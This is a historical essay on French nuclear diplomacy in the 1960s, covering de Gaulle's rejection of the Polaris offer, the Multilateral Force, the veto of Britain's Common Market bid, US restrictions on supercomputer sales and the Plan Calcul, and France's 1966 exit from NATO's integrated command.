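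De Gaulle was wrong about how quickly Polaris would age. Britain sent its first Polaris submarine on patrol in 1968 and kept the missile in service until 1996. The version it bought had a considerably longer range than the first French submarine missile. France developed its own missiles, as he had predicted, but it paid for that development and got a worse missile than it could have bought.

The objection also assumed that the United States was offering only what the Nassau text described. Kennedy had told Alphand two weeks earlier that more might be possible, but de Gaulle did not mention this. He said he was discussing the agreement only because the Americans and British had published it. If he had wanted Polaris, France's lack of warheads and submarines would have been a reason to ask for help with them. In the same press conference, he announced that France would build its own missile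 submarines (Canuel 2018, a dissertation on the French navy). So he wanted the capability Polaris would have given him, but built in France, even though it would come later.

De Gaulle's second objection was that a multilateral force contradicted the principle of national control. He said that under the Nassau plan Britain would put in all the nuclear weapons it had or would have, while the Americans would put in "some of theirs". If France handed its weapons to a force under foreign command, it would give up the independence for which it had built them.

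This was certainly true of one of the two NATO forces, the ships with mixed crews. It was much less true of the arrangement Kennedy described to Alphand, in which NATO would plan the targets in normal times but French officers would command French sailors. De Gaulle had already accepted stricter terms for the French units in Germany, but their warheads were American. He had never agreed to put French warheads under anyone else's orders. The Nassau text also gave him little reason to think the milder version would last, since it named a multilateral force as the purpose of the whole arrangement.

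De Gaulle's third objection concerned the exception for supreme national interests. He admitted that France could in theory take its weapons back in an extreme emergency, but asked how it could do so in practice in the middle of a nuclear war. A common force would be tied together by communications and mutual obligations, he said, and withdrawing one part might paralyse the rest just when it had to act.

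De Gaulle was probably mistaken, in a narrow sense, that France would find it hard to withdraw its submarines from NATO in a crisis. A French captain with a French crew, French radio codes and French warheads would need only an order from Paris. His objection was stronger politically. Withdrawing the submarines during a crisis would signal that France was about to fight alone, and its allies would put great pressure on it not to.

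At least one senior American seems to have agreed that the exception meant little. On the morning of the press conference, George Ball, the under-secretary of state, was in Bonn explaining the Nassau agreement to Adenauer, who remarked that if Britain or France used its force independently, everyone else would be drawn into the war. According to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Embassy in Germany to the Department of State*, Ball replied that Macmillan himself saw "little possibility of withdrawal and independent use", but had to satisfy a public that remembered Britain standing alone in 1940. Ball had a reason to play down the exception, because the Germans disliked it and he was trying to reassure them. Still, he was telling Bonn that it would matter little in practice, sixteen days after Kennedy had told Alphand that France could use it to fire on Moscow.

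### Was the offer open to negotiation?

The two conversations are central to a long dispute over whether de Gaulle rejected a real opportunity. Kennedy's messages suggest de Gaulle did. After the lunch with Alphand, Kennedy also met Charles Bohlen, his ambassador in Paris, at Palm Beach and sent him back in early January to tell de Gaulle in person that there was ample room to negotiate. Alphand believed Kennedy very much wanted France to postpone any final decision until the two governments had discussed the proposal in depth.

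Ball described the American aim differently. He told Adenauer that Washington had first wanted Britain to contribute only to a multilateral force, but had settled for an "intermediate position" because of Britain's special problems. In the long run, it hoped to turn the existing national forces into a multilateral one. The United States hoped France would cooperate, but it would not wait for French acceptance before going ahead. Ball had given a similar presentation to the NATO council in Paris before he went to Bonn, so the French had presumably heard most of this by the time de Gaulle spoke.

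Ball did not strictly contradict Kennedy and Bohlen, although he seemed to rule out what they had suggested was possible. Kennedy was offering national control for the present, and Ball was describing what Washington hoped would follow. Kennedy had told Alphand that he also wanted a multilateral force, to keep other European countries from building bombs. The French could reasonably fear that once they depended on an American missile, Washington would press them to merge their submarines into the multilateral force. They could see from Macmillan's predicament how quickly a supplier could change its mind.

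De Gaulle may also have decided before either man reached him. TIME repeated a story in the magazine *Paris-Match* that he had called in his ministers after Kennedy's proposal and rejected it outright. This is only a press report of a private meeting, but it is consistent with his failure to send experts to Washington to ask about warheads. He had nothing to lose by asking, and the answers would have shown how much Kennedy was prepared to give.

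In May 1963, according to the State Department record, Kennedy told the French foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, that he thought the "open door" he had held out at Nassau and the earlier offer of an attack submarine might have been the beginning of nuclear cooperation. Alphand, who was also present, said that France did not oppose such cooperation. Couve explained that France had not taken up the Nassau offer because the French accepted or rejected a proposal on principle, while the British decided on grounds of convenience and then adjusted the facts to fit the principle. His description of the British was unkind, but it fits what Macmillan had done with the Nassau text.

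Washington considered making France another nuclear offer in the summer of 1963. TIME's *Cold War* reported that it was willing to share nuclear knowledge if France would accept some form of multilateral deterrent. In *A Further Nuclear Offer to General De Gaulle*, Ball (1963) advised Kennedy against it on 8 August. He argued that de Gaulle would accept help only if it came without political conditions, and that unconditional help would damage American interests in Europe and NATO.

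By December Bohlen had reached much the same view, writing in *Memorandum From the Ambassador to France (Bohlen) to Secretary of State Rusk* that he was now "quite convinced" that de Gaulle was not interested in any conceivable American offer on atomic matters. Bohlen thought de Gaulle might pick up a few items that saved France money, but that even a major concession would not significantly change his policy. He left aside, however, what an early agreement to share atomic secrets might have achieved.

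His opinion deserves some weight because he had carried the message in January that there was room to negotiate, and so had reason to blame Ball if he thought Ball had ruined that chance. Kennedy was probably sincere, and he might have gone well beyond the published terms. But Kennedy wanted French weapons tied to NATO in return, and de Gaulle wanted weapons so that France could be free of such ties. More time might have led to a sale of some equipment, but it is hard to see how it would have led to an agreement like Britain's.

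### The Multilateral Force

The Multilateral Force (MLF) was mainly a plan for West Germany. Kennedy feared that if Britain and France both had nuclear weapons, the Germans would eventually want them too. He told Alphand it was essential to "give them the impression" of having a nuclear capability, with a European finger on the trigger. He did not yet know who would command the force or who would decide to fire its missiles.

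American officials had been discussing the idea since 1960 and had left it to the Europeans to work out a formula. Ball told Adenauer that after Nassau they could no longer wait for one. He preferred submarines because they were harder to find, though surface ships would be cheaper and would make mixed crews easier to manage. The planners eventually chose surface ships. TIME's *Europe* describes a fleet of 25 ships armed with Polaris missiles, with crews drawn from several NATO countries. The fleet would carry about 200 megatons, compared with three for the French force at the time. No country could take a ship for its own use, because its sailors would make up only part of the crew.

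Control was the difficult part. Kennedy had suggested an executive committee within NATO, which Ball said could act without delay. The European members would help pay for and crew the ships and would have some influence over plans and targets, but the United States could veto any missile launch.

The MLF was an improvement for West Germany, which had no bomb programme, and Adenauer promised Ball full cooperation "with vigor". But France was already building nuclear weapons under its own control, and in the MLF it would have paid for a share in weapons it could not fire. The MLF also offered much less influence over American decisions than de Gaulle had asked for in 1958, since it covered only one fleet and France would be one of many members.

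The French made little effort to stop the MLF at first. Couve told Rusk in April 1963 that "we don't object", and in May he told Kennedy that France did not wish to join but was not opposed. He was more worried that the MLF would increase Germany's desire for nuclear weapons. With Britain unenthusiastic and the smaller countries indifferent, he expected it to become an American–German project joined by the Italians and a few others.

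Kennedy answered that France's own force was a far greater temptation to the Germans. Couve partly admitted that France had set a bad example, but said that it had done everything by itself, and asked where Germany would find uranium or a test site. Kennedy pointed out that Israel had got uranium, and Couve conceded that France had been wrong to supply the Israelis.

French policy on this subject was not very steady either. The American intelligence report *Franco-German Military Nuclear Cooperation* (Hughes, 1963) noted that de Gaulle had said in January 1963 that he would not object to a West German nuclear capability, but that French officials had since retreated from this position.

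Rusk tried separately to bring France into the part of the Nassau plan that used existing forces. At their meeting in April he asked Couve to assign the two French squadrons in Germany that had access to American warheads. France would have lost no independence, since the United States controlled the warheads anyway. According to the State Department record, Couve agreed that the step would change almost nothing, which was one of his objections. NATO had already chosen the squadrons' targets, and he feared "an element of deception" in presenting the arrangement as something new. He also complained that the matter had become a manoeuvre in which France would look isolated if it refused and seem to have retreated if it accepted. By then de Gaulle had rejected the Nassau plan so publicly at his press conference that France could not easily join even a harmless part of it.

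The MLF lasted until the end of 1964 as a serious proposal. The US Navy sailed a destroyer with sailors from several NATO countries to show that mixed crews could work. Washington had insisted on an agreement by the end of the year or soon after, possibly with West Germany alone if no one else would join. This was close to what Couve had predicted. But the new Labour government in Britain disliked the mixed fleet and proposed a broader Atlantic force that would include national units. De Gaulle was by then openly hostile, and the Soviet Union objected to any arrangement that brought Germans nearer to nuclear weapons.

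At the December 1964 NATO meeting, the Americans "elaborately backed away" from their deadline, according to TIME's *NATO*. *N.A.T.O. May Change Nuclear Policy*, in Papers Past, connects this with a National Security Council memorandum instructing officials to do everything possible to reunite the alliance. Kennedy's successor, President Johnson, was unwilling to force on Europe a fleet that few Europeans wanted. The plan lingered for another year or two, and NATO then gave its members a part in nuclear planning through a committee instead.

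### The veto of Britain's entry to the Common Market

De Gaulle spent more of the press conference on Britain's application to join the European Economic Community, or Common Market, than on Polaris. The Community joined France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg in a single trading area. Britain had applied in 1961, and negotiations had been under way in Brussels since that October. De Gaulle now said that Britain was not ready to join, which in practice was a veto.

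In *Press conference given by General de Gaulle* (1963), de Gaulle's case against British entry into the European Community was mostly economic. Britain bought cheap food from the Americas and its former dominions and subsidised its own farmers, while the Six were building a system of fixed prices and common protection that French farmers needed. If Britain and its trading partners joined, the Community might grow to eleven, thirteen or eighteen members and lose its cohesion. He said it would end up as "a colossal Atlantic community under American dependence and direction".

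One explanation is that Nassau caused de Gaulle's veto of British entry into the Common Market. On this view, Macmillan had a choice between Europe and the United States in December 1962, and by accepting American missiles he convinced de Gaulle that Britain would always choose the Americans. The sequence of meetings fits this explanation. Macmillan visited de Gaulle at Rambouillet, near Paris, on 15 and 16 December and went on to Nassau two days later. Steininger (1996), in *Grossbritannien und de Gaulle*, a study of the British records, finds that Macmillan explained his nuclear difficulties at Rambouillet but did not bring up possible cooperation with France. At Nassau, Kennedy asked him whether Polaris would reduce Britain's chances of joining the Common Market, and Macmillan said it would make no difference.

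French ministers made political use of Nassau afterwards. On 16 January Couve told Luxembourg's foreign minister that Macmillan and Kennedy had secretly agreed there to create an Atlantic free-trade area and a European force directed against the *force de frappe*. The published text contains no such agreement, but the American Presidency Project's *Joint Statement Following Discussions With Prime Minister Macmillan* does record that Kennedy wanted the Brussels talks to end soon and successfully, which probably did not reassure de Gaulle.

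Peyrefitte rejects this explanation in *C'était de Gaulle* (1994). After the cabinet meeting of 19 December, two days before the Nassau agreement, de Gaulle told him that he was going to hold a press conference and dispose of the British application for good. Britain "does not know what it wants", de Gaulle said, and if the Six accepted its conditions, the Common Market would be joining the Commonwealth and not the other way round. Peyrefitte concludes that the decision was already final and that Nassau only gave de Gaulle another reason for it.

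This is better evidence than Peyrefitte's story about the 1958 memorandum, because this time he was a minister and heard de Gaulle himself. Other evidence supports this account. In the summer of 1961 de Gaulle warned the British that their application might prove "a very long business". In October 1962 Edward Heath, who led the British negotiators, told the cabinet that de Gaulle had no intention of being helpful. Couve told Kennedy that he too had felt since that month that Britain would be unable to join.

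But the dates are slightly weaker evidence than Peyrefitte thinks. Macmillan had described his nuclear problem at Rambouillet three days before the cabinet met, so de Gaulle could tell what Macmillan intended before the Nassau agreement was signed. The prospect of another Anglo-American arrangement could therefore have influenced a decision made on 19 December. It was probably not the main influence, since de Gaulle's objections about farming and Britain's place in Europe were much older.

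Other ministers may not have known that de Gaulle had decided. Louis Joxe, one of them, later told the British ambassador that at the 9 January cabinet meeting, de Gaulle did not contradict colleagues who mentioned an approaching success in Brussels. On 11 January, Couve assured Heath that nothing would prevent British entry once the economic problems were solved. Heath felt deceived when he heard the press conference. British diplomats in Paris suspected Couve had known that de Gaulle was about to block British entry, but not how forcefully he would do it.

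Britain had also tried to use nuclear help to keep its way into the EEC open. *France was offered deal on Polaris to remove EEC veto* (Macintyre, 1994) reports that on 2 January London authorised its ambassador, Pierson Dixon, to tell the French that Britain would consider nuclear cooperation once the Brussels talks had succeeded. Dixon feared that de Gaulle would "swallow any bait we offer him without taking the hook". Britain also had little to offer on its own, since it could not pass on American designs without Washington's permission.

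The other five members wanted to continue the negotiations, but French officials ended them on 29 January. Macmillan wrote in his diary that "all our policies at home and abroad are in ruins". He still had the Polaris agreement. Britain joined the Common Market ten years later, after de Gaulle's death.

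## What happened when Washington refused France large computers?

In the mid-1960s the United States refused to let the CEA buy the most powerful American computers for nuclear weapons work. In 1966 France launched the Plan Calcul, a programme to create a French computer industry, but the company at its centre stayed independent for less than ten years. France tested a hydrogen bomb in 1968 even though the restriction was still in force.

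### The directive of April 1964

The refusal followed from the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964), which McGeorge Bundy signed on 20 April, fifteen months after de Gaulle turned down Polaris. The memorandum opposed any new national nuclear force except one tied to NATO on the terms Britain had accepted at Nassau. It therefore reserved American help for Britain and, "given current French policy", ruled out help with French warheads or strategic delivery systems.

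The Atomic Energy Act was little help in blocking computer sales, because a computer was an ordinary commercial product that a university or a weather service might also buy. The directive, however, covered sales of equipment and exchanges between private companies, whether direct or through third parties. Officials were to stop anything reasonably likely to help the French force by significantly affecting its "timing, quality or costs". That included a computer that was not essential but would save the French a good deal of money. Officials were also to stop any sale that would identify the United States as a major supplier, even if it made little technical difference.

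The first disputes came within months. On 23 November 1964 Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the AEC, wrote to Bundy about a French request for 63 kilograms of uranium-235 and about two computers that American companies wanted to sell to France. Rusk replied in *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant* that the directive had only restated existing policy, and that officials should take "equally great pains" not to deny France things that would not help its nuclear force.

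Rusk wanted to approve the sale of uranium-235 quickly. France had asked for it under the 1959 agreement on a submarine reactor, and a refusal would look like a broken promise while causing the French only minor inconvenience. No such promise covered the two computers. Rusk thought the main question was whether blocking their sale would hold back the French programme enough to justify interfering in private trade. He called the matter "complex and difficult" and asked for more time.

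Rusk did not name the machines. Accounts of the episode usually mention the Control Data 6600, the fastest computer in the world when the American company Control Data released it in 1964. The formal American position appeared in an exchange of letters between Henry Fowler, the US Treasury secretary, and Michel Debré, by then the French finance minister. Their terms overlapped only from January 1966 to May 1968, so the exchange took place at least a year after Seaborg raised the matter.

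Lodal and Sonnenfeldt wrote in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, addressed to Henry Kissinger in 1975, that Fowler cited American policy and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 as grounds for refusing computers for weapons design. The treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and its members promised not to take part in such tests by anyone else. France had not signed it and was testing in the atmosphere over the Pacific from 1966. As Fowler read the treaty, an American company that sold France a computer for designing a bomb might be helping to test it.

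Lodal and Sonnenfeldt saw "little basis" for this reading, and it seems strained, because a computer contributes only indirectly to an explosion. It was easier to defend in the 1960s than in 1975, when France had moved its tests underground. Fowler could use the treaty to present a political choice as a legal duty, but the president could have allowed the sales by changing his own directive, whereas he needed Congress's approval to share weapon designs.

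### Did the refusal slow the French bomb?

Weapon designers use computers to calculate, in very small time steps, how the materials in a bomb compress, heat up and react. A faster computer lets them model the bomb in smaller pieces or try more versions of a design before testing one. According to an American government study from about December 1970, described by the Wilson Center, the French needed more powerful computers to "produce more reliable and effective nuclear weapons".

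The CEA had already received an IBM 7030, the fastest computer before the Control Data 6600, in November 1963, five months before the directive. According to some French accounts, CEA staff also ran weapons calculations on a Control Data machine at a civilian firm. This is plausible, since it is easier to control where a computer goes through a licence than to control how people use it.

The refusal probably contributed little to the hydrogen bomb's delay. French physicists lacked a workable design, and a better computer could have helped them check ideas but could not have supplied that design. The refusal may still have slowed the CEA's refinement of its warheads and perhaps led to some extra test explosions.

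### How the rules loosened

Washington restricted France's purchases of large computers but did not ban them all. By 1971 it required special assurances, presumably that nobody would use the machine for weapons, before a company could export an advanced computer to France or assemble one there. The rule on assembly mattered because American companies, including IBM, had factories in France.

President Nixon, who took office in 1969, wanted better relations with Paris. In March 1971 he allowed France to import more powerful computers, a decision summarised in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *National Security Decision Memorandum 103, 'Military Cooperation with France'* (1971). It was a compromise, because computer sales had caused "heavy controversy" inside the government.

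The next month, Kissinger (1971) set the new limit in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*. France would have to give assurances only for computers with a "maximum theoretical bus rate" above 200 million bits per second. This measures how fast data can move between a computer's parts, not how fast the computer calculates. Kissinger asked officials to look into better measures of performance, a problem that has come up again with controls on AI chips. The State Department had its embassy tell the French about the limit orally and give examples of computers above and below it.

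French weapon designers still could not get the largest computers, though American officials gave conflicting answers. In 1974 IBM asked whether it should pursue French interest in one of its computers for the CEA's weapons work, and the U.S. government advised it not to. That year Kissinger told the French that he would look sympathetically on a request for a Control Data 7600, the successor to the 6600. The Defense Department also indicated that there would be no problem, so the French ordered one through Control Data's French affiliate.

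Control Data applied for an export licence in July 1975. Officials in three agencies, including the State Department, held up the application because their only written guidance, the 1964 directive and the Fowler–Debré letters, required them to refuse it. Meanwhile, IBM had heard about the order and was furious that a competitor might get a sale that IBM had been told to give up.

Lodal and Sonnenfeldt suggested approving one large computer and letting the French choose the maker, which would address IBM's complaint. Other officials wanted something in return, such as a French signature on the test ban treaty or tighter limits on French nuclear exports. The two advisers doubted that a single computer would be enough to get either. Kissinger rejected their recommendation, and in November a French official was still asking about the order, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Memorandum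 of Conversation between Roger C. Molander and M. Conze* (1975).

By May 1976 Kissinger favoured the sale. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*, he proposed an exception that would leave the 1964 policy in place. He argued the French programme was now so advanced that a refusal would achieve little. It might slow the French "somewhat", but they could try to combine several less powerful American computers they already had. He also feared a refusal would discourage France from cooperating with the American military and from keeping its tests underground.

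Kissinger also wanted to use the sale as an incentive for France to be more helpful on nuclear exports. He advised Ford to withhold approval until after satisfactory talks with President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, who was about to make a state visit. The State Department's *France, 1973–1976* records that France had told Kissinger that March it saw no reason not to sign agreements to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. Ford did not mark a decision on the memorandum.

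Kissinger's argument shows that the French computer programme had done little for the CEA's weapon designers, whom Washington had originally refused. Ten years after the programme began, they still wanted an American computer, which Kissinger described as having "very great practical and symbolic significance" for the French government. He expected them to use an American fallback if they could not get it.

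### The Bull affair

French worries about computers began before the American refusal, although French accounts often present the Plan Calcul as an answer to it. France's main computer maker, the Compagnie des Machines Bull, ran into financial trouble in 1963, and the American company General Electric offered to buy a stake. French ministers blocked the offer early in 1964 and tried to arrange a rescue with French money, but the rescue did not raise enough. Later that year they let General Electric take about half of the business.

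An interministerial committee was already dealing with Bull on 4 February 1964, eleven weeks before Bundy signed his directive. The government's concern about foreign control of the computer industry therefore predated the refusal of computers to the CEA, though the refusal gave that concern a military side. *Plan Calcul* (2022), a history based on the programme's archives, cites a secret French report of February 1966 on computers and arms programmes, and a paper from April on the CEA's position. It also cites a secret paper of August 1965 on working with Britain, so officials had at least considered a partner.

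Many Europeans also worried about a "technology gap" with the United States. A chapter of that name in the State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues* opens with a telegram from the Paris embassy in January 1966. In 1967 the journalist Jean-Jacques Servan-Schreiber published a best-selling book about the American economic challenge, *Le défi américain*.

Britain had American help with its nuclear weapons, and its weapons laboratory had an IBM 7030 before the CEA did. Yet the British government also backed a merger of British computer makers into a national company, ICL, in 1968. Fear of IBM was evidently enough to produce such a policy without an American refusal. France would probably have tried something like the Plan Calcul anyway, but the refusal made it easier to argue for, because if Washington could stop the CEA from buying a computer, it could stop other French buyers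 too.

### The Plan Calcul and CII

De Gaulle and his ministers took the main decisions on 19 July 1966. The government chose Robert Galley, an engineer from the CEA, to run the programme. Seven years later, as defence minister, Galley asked Washington for help with French warheads.

The programme's central company was the Compagnie internationale pour l'informatique (CII), which French industrial groups formed in December 1966 by merging two smaller computer makers. The planners wanted to keep the programme French. They began it without Bull, the country's largest computer maker, because General Electric now had so much control over the company.

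In April 1967 the state signed an agreement with CII in which it agreed to provide several hundred million francs over five years, largely for research and development. This was a small sum compared with the cost of the nuclear force. The government also founded a research institute, IRIA, now called Inria.

CII needed something to sell while it developed its own computers, so it sold the Sigma 7, designed by the Californian company Scientific Data Systems, under licence as the CII 10070. Its later Iris 80 followed the same basic design. Licensing a proven design was sensible for a new company, but it made the French alternative to American computers partly American, unlike the bomb, which the CEA designed itself.

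CII also failed to meet the need that had caused the quarrel with Washington. Officials discussed a large machine called the P4 in a classified defence paper of December 1967, but CII never sold a computer that could compete with Control Data's fastest. Its ordinary business was in trouble too. By December 1968 officials were discussing CII's "problems" in a confidential paper, and in January 1969 they were considering revising the agreement, less than two years after signing it.

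In 1973 CII joined Siemens of West Germany and Philips of the Netherlands in Unidata, an alliance meant to compete with IBM across Europe. Giscard's government abandoned it in 1975 and decided to merge CII with Bull. General Electric had bought into Bull in 1964 and sold its computer business to another American company, Honeywell, in 1970, so the merged company was partly American-owned. French shareholders held the majority, which the government had not managed to keep in the 1964 deal.

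### Why did the bomb last and the computer company fail?

French historians often use the word "arsenal" for a system in which the state pays for a product, directs the work and buys the result, as it does with weapons. According to *Plan Calcul*, the government had wanted to set up a normal industry rather than an arsenal, but it became CII's source of funds, its entrepreneur and its customer. In 1968 Galley's office even took part in choosing computers for air traffic control and for the Ministry of Equipment.

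State-run development suited the bomb very well. The French armed forces could not buy a better warhead elsewhere, so the CEA's warhead only had to work. French computers, however, had to compete with IBM's, which banks and factories could buy and many civil servants wanted to buy too. In *Le Colbertisme "high tech"* (1992), Elie Cohen argues more broadly that the French state did well in large projects where it controlled the market, and badly where its companies had to win customers.

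Others have blamed particular decisions. The journalists Jean-Michel Quatrepoint and Jacques Jublin referred to the "assassination" of the Plan Calcul in the title of their 1976 book. Jean-Pierre Brulé, who ran the merged company and had an obvious interest in defending the merger, called his 1993 book *L'informatique, malade de l'État*, roughly "Computing, made ill by the state". But CII already depended on state support and an American design in the late 1960s, so the 1975 decision can't be the whole explanation. Unidata might have given CII a larger market, though three companies with different machines would have had trouble agreeing on what to sell.

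The two American refusals also differed in scope. No French customer could buy an American bomb design, but the computer restrictions applied only to the most powerful machines and mainly to one use. Other French buyers could still get American computers. Washington therefore created a need at the CEA but no protected market for CII. A few machines for weapon designers could not support a whole industry, especially because computers, unlike bombs, were out of date within a few years.

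Bull survived, and the French government nationalised it in 1982. In the 2000s it began building supercomputers with American processors for the CEA's weapons division, including Tera 100 in 2010.

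## What did France leave in 1966, and how far was the bomb the reason?

In March 1966 de Gaulle took France out of NATO's integrated command and told his allies to remove their bases and headquarters from French soil. France stayed in the alliance, remaining a party to the treaty of April 1949 and keeping its seat on the North Atlantic Council, where the member governments meet.

People confuse the alliance with its organisation because they use "NATO" for both. A French government speaker complained about this in the National Assembly on 14 April 1966, and hinted that some people liked the ambiguity. In the English translation, Fordham University's *France's View of the Atlantic Alliance and NATO, 1966* (1966), he defined the organisation as a group of international commands under the strongest partner. France objected to these commands and to the thousands of foreign officers and soldiers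 who came with them.

### The fleets, 1959–1964

De Gaulle began with the navy on 6 March 1959, when France notified its allies that it was taking back wartime control of its Mediterranean fleet. The ships were already under French command in peacetime. In its note, which appears in the State Department's *Telegram From the Mission at the North Atlantic Treaty Organization*, France argued that the fleet had to protect the crossing to North Africa, for troops going to Algeria and later for oil from the Sahara, and that the allies had shown no "real solidarity" with France there. The note did not mention nuclear weapons.

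After a dinner at the British embassy in Paris, Spaak, NATO's secretary general, told Louis Joxe, a senior French diplomat, that he thought the real issue was control of the bomb. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in France to the Department of State*, Joxe disagreed and said that de Gaulle opposed the integration of forces. Joxe traced the dispute to a United Nations vote on Algeria in December 1958, in which the United States had abstained instead of supporting France. Another French official had already given the Americans the same explanation. Both men had reason to play down a quarrel over nuclear weapons, but de Gaulle also spoke of Africa ten days later, when the American ambassador asked him about the fleet.

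France next withdrew its Atlantic and Channel fleets, in June 1963. Algeria could not explain this step, because it had been independent for a year. By January 1964 only five French submarines remained committed to NATO in the Atlantic. In April 1964 France stopped its naval officers from serving on NATO's naval staffs.

The State Department's *Circular Telegram From the Department of State to the Posts* (1964) called this a "cat-and-mouse game" in which France took care that no single step would cause a crisis. American officials did not expect drastic action soon, because they thought France would lose too much by withdrawing its army and air force as well. It would give up its part in NATO's planning and air defence, and its air units in Germany would no longer train with American nuclear weapons. The officials were right about most of these losses but overestimated how much de Gaulle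 would mind them.

### The letter to Johnson

At a press conference on 21 February 1966, de Gaulle still seemed to be planning small steps. In *Conférence de presse du général de Gaulle* (1966), he said that France would go on changing its arrangements with NATO until April 1969, when the treaty first allowed members to leave, and would do so gradually to avoid inconveniencing its allies. An American diplomat told TIME that 1969 was "quite a long way off".

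Two weeks later, on 7 March, Couve de Murville handed Ambassador Bohlen a letter for President Johnson that covered all the remaining steps together. In *Letter From President de Gaulle to President Johnson*, de Gaulle promised that France would fight beside any ally that suffered unprovoked aggression, and would remain in the treaty after 1969 unless relations between East and West changed fundamentally. But France would no longer take part in the integrated commands or place forces at NATO's disposal. It also intended to recover full sovereignty over its territory. De Gaulle said allied forces had impaired that sovereignty through their permanent presence and regular use of French airspace.

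In a memorandum to the other fourteen members, the French Government (1966) said it had not proposed negotiations because all its partners wanted to keep or strengthen the existing system, so talks were bound to fail. The U.S. Government (1966) answered on 12 April that it had invited French proposals for several years. Each side had a point. Eisenhower had politely declined de Gaulle's memorandum of September 1958, so de Gaulle had little reason to expect better from Johnson. But the 1958 memorandum proposed a new body above NATO, and as late as May 1964 American officials noted that France had not said how it wanted to reform NATO's commands.

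Johnson sent his full reply on 22 March, which *Documents on French withdrawal from NATO* reproduces. He was "puzzled" by the argument about sovereignty, because France had invited the allied forces, and he considered that a wise use of its sovereignty. His main objection was that a promise to fight was not enough to deter an attack unless the allies had agreed on commanders and plans beforehand. He wrote that relying on separate national forces had "proved disastrous in the past". He ended by saying that France's place would be waiting whenever it chose to return.

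President Johnson's response was milder than some of his advisers wanted. According to the Sun Journal, an American newspaper, Acheson and Ball were among those who wanted to punish France. Johnson told McNamara that when a man asks you to leave his house, "you get your hat and go".

### The removal of the bases

France said its forces in Germany would leave NATO command on 1 July 1966, and that foreign bases and headquarters had to be out of France by 1 April 1967. The Americans objected to the second date because their agreements with France on depots, air bases, a headquarters and a pipeline were to last as long as the North Atlantic Treaty, unless both governments decided otherwise. They offered to end the agreements after a year of consultation and a further year's notice. De Gaulle rejected this, as the New Zealand newspaper The Press reported in *FORMALLY REJECTED* (1966), and told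 them to stop arguing about legal technicalities. The Americans seem to have had the better legal case, since France was keeping the treaty while cancelling agreements tied to it, but they could hardly keep soldiers in France against its government's wishes.

CVCE's *Political consultations on defence after France's withdrawal from NATO's integrated command* reports nearly 30,000 allied soldiers permanently in France, or nearly 80,000 people with their families. TIME counted 26,000 American servicemen and 14 American air bases. Theatrum Belli's *Le Général de Gaulle retire la France du commandement intégré de l'OTAN* reports about thirty air and ground bases, with 37,000 civilian employees. The withdrawal was expensive for France too, because nearly 50,000 French people made their living directly or indirectly from the bases.

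The allies met the deadline. NATO's supreme headquarters in Europe, SHAPE, moved from the outskirts of Paris to Mons in Belgium. France had offered to let the Council stay in Paris, but the British, who led the allied response, wanted it moved and offered London. The allies chose Brussels. The British had been studying a possible French withdrawal since 1963, so only the short deadline really surprised them. The Americans had also prepared for an eviction, and by 1966 they were supplying their army in Germany through Antwerp, Rotterdam and Hamburg instead of French ports.

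### Was the bomb the reason?

In its memorandum, the French government gave the bomb as one reason among several. It wrote that France was equipping itself with atomic weapons, "the very nature of which precludes her integration". It also argued that the Soviet threat was less immediate, that Europe had recovered economically, that the Soviet Union could now match American nuclear power, and that the world's crises had moved to Asia. De Gaulle had made much the same case in February, when he said that an atomic power had responsibilities it could not hand to anyone else.

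The nuclear argument explains why France would not put its bombers under NATO, but they had never been under it. In 1966 France withdrew its army and air units in Germany from NATO command. Their only nuclear weapons were American. France could have left those units under NATO and still kept its own bomb under national control. Britain stayed in the integrated command although it had a bomb, and Greece, which had no bomb, left in 1974 after Turkey invaded Cyprus.

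Pincé (2024), in *Défense européenne*, makes a better argument from strategy. McNamara's strategy of flexible response involved a long conventional battle near the Iron Curtain before anyone used nuclear weapons. France could not afford the army for such a battle, and its Mirage IVs were useful only for threatening cities. If an American general commanded the French divisions in Germany, he would in effect help decide when France had to choose whether to use its bomb. Pincé concludes that the wish to make its own nuclear decisions led France to withdraw.

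This argument is persuasive, though French planners may have worked out part of the logic afterwards. Their White Paper of 1972 set out a sequence in which the army would fight near the frontier, short-range nuclear weapons would give a last warning, and the strategic force would then strike. To carry out that plan, France needed to control its army as well as its bombers.

The bomb also made withdrawal easier to risk. The first Mirage IVs had been on alert for seventeen months when de Gaulle wrote to Johnson, and he could tell the French that they had their own deterrent. But geography probably helped him at least as much. American, British and West German troops still stood between France and the Soviet army, and they would have to fight there whether or not France belonged to the command. West Germany, on the front line, could not have taken the same risk.

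De Gaulle's other reasons did not depend on the bomb. He had objected to integration since returning to power, and he took his first step against it, over the Mediterranean fleet, eleven months before France's first nuclear test. According to Theatrum Belli, he complained to his ministers on 23 March 1966 that integration worked in only one direction, because American forces stayed under American command and allied forces came under American command too. He also disliked the use of bases in France for operations he opposed, notably in the Congo.

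The Vietnam war made French fears of being drawn into an American conflict more urgent. De Gaulle warned in February that an American war in Asia might grow into a world war, and that the bases and headquarters in France would then draw the country in automatically. In April the government's speaker was more careful. He admitted that NATO had not stopped France from fighting in Indochina and Algeria, but said the danger was that France might be drawn into something it did not want to do. "Automatically" was an exaggeration, since the treaty did not cover Asia and no European member sent combat troops to Vietnam. Still, if the war had spread to the Soviet Union, American air bases in France would have been obvious targets.

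De Gaulle also wanted better relations with Moscow, which he visited in June 1966. Vaïsse (2009), in *France and NATO*, contrasts the American approach of negotiating bloc to bloc with the French hope that both blocs would eventually dissolve. Leaving the American-led command would have suited this policy even if France had no bomb, although having one may have made Soviet leaders pay more attention to France.

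France would therefore probably have loosened its ties with the command even without a nuclear force, but it might not have gone so far or so fast. The American refusal to help with that force is harder to connect with the decision. Vaïsse includes it among the quarrels that led up to 1966, but it appears in neither de Gaulle's letter nor the French memorandum. By then de Gaulle was complaining about American control of French territory and forces.

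### What each side lost and kept

France lost access to American nuclear warheads. A September 1960 agreement had provided them for French forces in Germany assigned to NATO, and Washington pointed out that the agreement would lapse by its own terms once France ended the assignment. American officials confirmed in May that only forces with a NATO role would get the weapons, according to The Press' *NUCLEAR WEAPONS* (1966). The loss mattered to the army because Pluton, France's own short-range nuclear missile, did not enter service until 1974.

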